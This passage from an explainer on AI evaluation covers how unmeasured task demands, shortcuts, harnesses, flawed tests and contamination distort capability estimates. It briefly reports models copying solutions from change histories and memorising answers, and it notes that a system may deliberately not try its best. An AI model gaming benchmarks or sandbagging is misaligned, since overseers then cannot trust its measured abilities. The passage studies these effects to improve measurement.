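A shortcut has the opposite effect. Suppose the capability is one unit below the demand, which gives a success rate of 0.27, but a shortcut rescues half of the attempts that would otherwise fail. The success rate is then 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 63%, which corresponds to a margin of 0.55. The true margin is −1, so the estimate is about 1.55 units too high. If the shortcut works with probability s, the formula is

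error = −log(1 − s) + log(1 + s × e^(−m)).

| True margin | Error when the system meets an unmeasured demand 70% of the time | Error when a shortcut works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.37 | +3.09 |
| −1 | −0.46 | +1.55 |
| 0 | −0.62 | +1.10 |
| 1 | −0.95 | +0.86 |
| 3 | −2.31 | +0.72 |

The unmeasured demand lowers the estimates of the strongest systems most. No system can pass more than 70% of these tasks, however capable it is, so its estimated margin can never exceed 0.85. The shortcut inflates the estimates of the weakest systems most. Both errors make systems look more alike than they are. Two systems with margins of −3 and 3 are six units apart, but their estimates are only about 4.1 units apart with the unmeasured demand and 3.6 with the shortcut.

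These figures assume a slope of 1. For a slope of k, the formulas use the true margin and the error, both measured in capability-scale units, multiplied by k. The figures also assume that all tasks are at a single level of demand. Results from a test that covers several levels may contain signs that a demand was omitted, depending on how that demand varies.

### Constant demands, rising demands and demands that disappear

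Suppose every question in a test requires a language model to answer in a strict format, and the model manages this 70% of the time. Its success rate then levels off near 70% even on the easiest questions. An evaluator can see this plateau by plotting success against difficulty, but only if the test includes easy questions. If all the questions are equally hard, the plateau doesn't show, and the capability estimate will not carry over to other difficulty levels. For example, if this model has a capability of 3 and takes only questions with a difficulty of 2, its estimated capability is about 2.05. The evaluator would then predict 89% success on questions with a difficulty of 0, but the real rate would be 67%.

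When an unmeasured demand rises with a measured one, the success rate shows no plateau. For example, an evaluator might forget to record an arena's time limit. Distant rewards take longer to reach, so the demand for speed rises with distance. An agent might navigate well enough for a distance of 6 but run out of time on half its attempts at a distance of 4. If these two limits act independently, its success rate crosses 50% at about 3.8, and the evaluator takes that to be its navigation level. The agent usually reaches close rewards and often misses distant ones, as a poor navigator would. Predictions based on this level will be fairly good in other arenas with the same time limit. Only a test that changes the time limit while keeping the distance fixed could distinguish poor navigation from lack of time.

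Some tests make demands that real use doesn't. If the model in the earlier example no longer has to follow the strict format, its success rate on questions one unit below its capability rises from 51% to 73%, so the evaluator has underestimated it. Losing a shortcut is more dangerous, because the system that passed 63% of the test tasks with it would pass only 27% without it, and its user would have had no warning. A demand that appears only in use is worse still, because no analysis of the test results could reveal it.

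### Memory demands in the software around a model

A *harness* is the software that connects a language model to a task. It determines what the model can see, which tools it can use and what information it keeps from one step to the next. The same task can therefore make different demands on the model in different harnesses.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which an AI system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score compares how many actions the system takes with how many people need. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

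| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's best score was 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning and 62.7% when it could not, although the two scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort the gap is about 36 points. The lower score understates the model's ability to work out the rules of a game, because it worked them out almost every time when it had its earlier reasoning.

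The effect of effort also depends on the harness. Scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% under the Standard harness but barely change under the Provider Adapter. Perhaps the model has to reconstruct its understanding of the game each turn under the Standard harness, so extra reasoning helps more. But the model scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort, twice its score at low effort, which doesn't fit this explanation very well.

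OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a similar account of an earlier model. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, and it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with the later model support the same conclusion. Because OpenAI changed both settings, these two scores do not show how much each one contributed. Testing all four combinations of the settings would separate their effects.

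ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a shared interface allows fair comparisons and that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under it. This is reasonable if the test should measure how well a model decides what to write down. Someone who plans to use the model in a product that retains its reasoning will learn more from the other score. For tests of this kind, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, treats the model and harness together as the thing under test, and warns that an ability estimated from the results partly reflects the harness.

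Comparisons go wrong when the harness changes along with the model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement. Harnesses affect other companies' models too. The same article notes that one built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

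An evaluator could include the harness in a measurement layout by rating each instance's demand for carrying information between turns, with higher ratings when the harness discards more. The evaluator could not use the percentages above directly in the logistic formula, because they measure efficiency compared with people rather than the share of games passed. The layout would need the result for each level of each game.

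### Coding tests that reject correct solutions

Sometimes the unmeasured demand comes from how solutions are marked. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and its solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

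In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that a correct solution need not have. The tests for one problem import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that are not in the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that dealt with three.

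To pass these problems, a model needs both programming skill and a lucky guess about someone else's code. A layout that records only how hard the programming is would treat the failures as evidence of poor programming. The 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. This is a rough estimate because some solutions will match the hidden requirements by chance and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. Still, score differences between models near the top of this benchmark are weak evidence of differences in programming skill.

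OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because the model would tend to pass problems whose tests accept half-finished work, and those problems would rarely have come up for review.

The later audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found errors in both directions. It covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, compared with 249 for the engineers. In 9.4% of the benchmark, the most common fault the engineers identified was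 tests that let incomplete solutions pass, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The gap between the two reviews suggests that people and agents will disagree about how many unmeasured demands there are even when they are looking for them.

### Answers a model has already seen

A model may pass a test because the answer was in its training data. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this data contamination and notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether it has happened, because training sets are enormous and companies keep many of them private.

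OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was probably added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. It had apparently learned the hidden requirement from public documents.

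OpenAI then had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to extract details of each problem from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many of their passes depended on it.

A remembered answer counts as a shortcut in the error formula. A model that remembers half of the answers to problems slightly beyond its ability gets the same 1.55-unit boost as in the earlier calculation. On SWE-bench Verified, both this boost and the penalty from overly strict tests affect scores, and there is no reason for the two to cancel out. A model that has read more of the projects' history can look like a better programmer than one that has read less. Models can also get ready-made answers from outside their training data. The Decoder's *OpenAI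 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

A system may also not try its best, and its results then understate its capabilities, much as they do when a task makes a demand nobody measured.

### How the form of a question affects small models

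A confusing question can make demands beyond the ability it is meant to test. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether such extra demands affect weaker language models more than stronger ones. They tested four abilities in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, all small or old by current standards. For each ability, they compared a method with low extra demands to one with high extra demands.

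| Ability | Lower-demand method | Higher-demand method |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | compare the probabilities of given answers | write the answer |
| Problems with a tempting wrong answer | compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | write the answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | read off the word's probability | ask which word comes next |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | compare the probabilities of two sentences | ask which sentence is more grammatical |

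Models generally did better with the lower-demand method, and the gap between methods tended to shrink as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for every ability except solving problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the Pythia family of models, though, the gap stayed fairly flat on several tests. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten points in its training, on digit patterns and word prediction. Each ability appeared earlier with the lower-demand methods, so when an ability seems to emerge depends partly on how researchers test for it.

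Guessing could produce some of these gaps even if the tasks made no extra demands. A model that knows nothing will pick the right answer from two options about half the time, but will almost never write it unaided. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because both methods involve choosing between two sentences. Its evidence is weaker (p = 0.046), and some model families scored close to chance whenever they had to answer the question in words.

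Setting guessing aside, the shrinking gap suggests that larger models meet the extra demands more reliably. If every model met them with the same probability, the gap in log-odds would grow with capability, according to the error formula. An evaluator who tests models only by asking them questions may therefore overestimate how much more large models know about grammar than small ones. In the earlier table, by contrast, omitting a demand made systems look more alike, because every system met that demand equally often.

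*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) partly replicates the pattern in 17 newer models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. Pasternak tested them on 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is stressed. When someone asks who received a book from Phil, for example, the answer should stress the recipient, not the book. The smaller models did worse when asked to choose the better sentence than when Pasternak compared the probabilities they gave to the two sentences, as Hu and Frank's results would suggest. But several larger models did better when asked, some by a wide margin. Gemma 4 31B had the best result, 95.3% correct.

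Pasternak's explanation is that reading off probabilities also makes an extra demand. Models rarely put a word in capitals or bold without a reason, so both sentences are improbable and the comparison between them is noisy. He tested this by replacing the usual marks with random strings of symbols, which are even less natural. Accuracy fell more for the probability method than for the direct choice between sentences. With ordinary marks, the direct choice was significantly better in 5 of 34 combinations of model and prompt, and with random symbols it was better in 12. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all", likewise found that explicit questions generally did better than reading off probabilities. Every method makes some extra demands, and which one makes the fewest depends on the model and the material.

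### What control tasks and error patterns can show

In the three-task example, the evaluator could add a matched control task with the same ramp and the same need for navigation and memory, but with no hidden object. If the system passes, the probability that object permanence is absent rises from 0.62 to 0.82, because an inability to climb ramps is then a much less likely explanation for the earlier failures. If it fails, the probability drops to 0.52, because the ramp is then a more likely explanation. The evaluator doesn't need to know that ramps matter, as long as the control includes them.

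A control task cannot detect the effect of a demand if it removes that demand along with the one being studied. Agent 8, a simulated agent in the blind test, failed 90% of tasks with a bright green screen. Burden and colleagues' control tasks kept the reward visible by leaving out the screens or making them transparent, which also removed the colour. Finding this agent's weakness would require a control with the same green screen beside a visible reward.

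Controls can also uncover shortcuts. Pasternak reran all his sentence pairs without the context that makes one version better. Larger models still scored slightly above chance, so some of their correct answers could come from a general preference for stressing certain words. They scored much higher with the context, which shows that they were using it. Testers can check for memorised answers with a new problem that has the same demands but different names and numbers. A clear drop in score would suggest that the model had memorised the original, although rewriting a problem can also change its difficulty.

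Evaluators who can't add tasks can look for patterns in the errors on the tasks they have, by grouping the instances by some feature and comparing each group's predicted pass rate with its actual one. Suppose a layout predicts 90% success on 100 instances and the system passes only 60. The standard error of the predicted rate is about 3 percentage points, so chance alone would practically never produce this gap, and whatever these instances have in common is worth investigating. Passes are worth investigating as much as failures, as the 31 nearly impossible problems show.

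This check finds demands that affect some groups of instances more than others, provided the evaluator thinks of the right grouping. It may miss a constant demand if the test has no easy instances, and it cannot find a demand that always accompanies a measured one. Agent 23's predictions were almost perfect, so its errors had no pattern. Trying many groupings also produces false alarms.

### Terms for task families and held-out benchmarks

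An evaluator may suspect that a whole family of tasks makes some extra demand without knowing what it is. The layout can then include a separate term for each family:

probability of success = σ(capability − demand + family effect).

The prior for the family effects is usually a normal distribution with a mean of 0. If a system does unexpectedly badly on grid tasks, the grid term can become negative and account for some of the poor results, so the estimates of the system's capabilities fall less. The same kind of term can represent the effect of a harness or a way of asking questions. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends treating such conditions as part of the measurement, and points out that a model's results on a set of programming problems can change when only the prompt format changes.

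With a family term, Agent 23's failures would have had two possible explanations, a platform problem and a family effect. The test could not separate them, so the estimate of platform ability should have become less certain, which would have been more accurate than the confident wrong answer. But a family term can also absorb a real weakness. If only one family of tasks requires object permanence, a system that lacks it looks just like a system with a negative effect for that family.

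Family terms also can't be used to detect a demand that all the families share, because the capability and the family effects can offset each other, as the capabilities and the intercept can in Prunty and colleagues' layout. The prior resolves this by assuming that the family effects average about zero, which the data don't establish. A prediction for a new family should account for the spread of the effects. With a margin of 1 and family effects with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of success in a new family could plausibly be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.95.

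Withholding a whole benchmark tests whether a profile depends on peculiarities of the benchmarks used to estimate it. In ADeLe, predictions were noticeably less accurate on withheld benchmarks, a problem that withholding random questions from familiar tasks would have hidden. Poor predictions on a withheld benchmark show that something does not transfer from the other benchmarks, such as a shortcut or a demand for a particular answer format. They do not identify the cause, which could also be a faulty linking function.

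A good result on a withheld benchmark is reassuring only if that benchmark differs from the others in the ways that matter. If all the benchmarks use the same harness, or all have been on the internet for years, success on one cannot rule out errors that affect them all. Newly written questions are a better check for memorised answers. Stanford AIMS Lab cites LiveCodeBench, which takes its problems from current programming contests so that they are newer than the models' training data. For the same reason, OpenAI argues for benchmarks that experts write privately.

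### Reporting a range of estimates

These checks won't catch every omission, but an evaluator can still show how much the remaining ones would matter by repeating the estimate under different assumptions. Suppose an agent passes 51% of instances with a demand of 2. The table gives the capability level that would produce this result under each assumption, with a slope of 1.

| Assumption | Estimated capability |
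|---|---|
| A shortcut works 30% of the time | 1.2 |
| A shortcut works 20% of the time | 1.5 |
| A shortcut works 10% of the time | 1.8 |
| Nothing is missing from the model | 2.0 |
| The agent meets an unmeasured demand 90% of the time | 2.3 |
| The agent meets an unmeasured demand 80% of the time | 2.6 |
| The agent meets an unmeasured demand 70% of the time | 3.0 |

If no demand is missing, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.4 with 100 instances, and from 2.00 to 2.08 with 10,000. The range in the table, from 1.2 to 3.0, doesn't narrow, because more results of the same kind contain no information about a missing demand. The narrow interval on its own would therefore make the estimate look more certain than it is.

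An evaluator cannot tell from the range whether a demand was omitted, and the range depends on which possibilities the evaluator considers plausible. Audits and paired tests can make that choice less arbitrary. For example, at least 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were found to be flawed, which is a reason to consider a substantial unmeasured demand there. Which end of the range matters depends on the decision. Someone checking for a dangerous capability should worry about the high estimates, while someone who intends to rely on the system should plan for the low ones.

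The evaluator can also include the possibility of an omission in the model. In the three-task example, suppose the evaluator doesn't know about the ramp but allows a 10% chance that the system has some unknown weakness that only the hidden-reward task exposes. If the same three results keep occurring, the probability that object permanence is absent approaches 0.91 instead of 1. This is well above the correct 2/3, because 10% underestimates how often systems cannot climb the ramp. But it stops the evaluator from becoming certain, so a control task can still change the conclusion.
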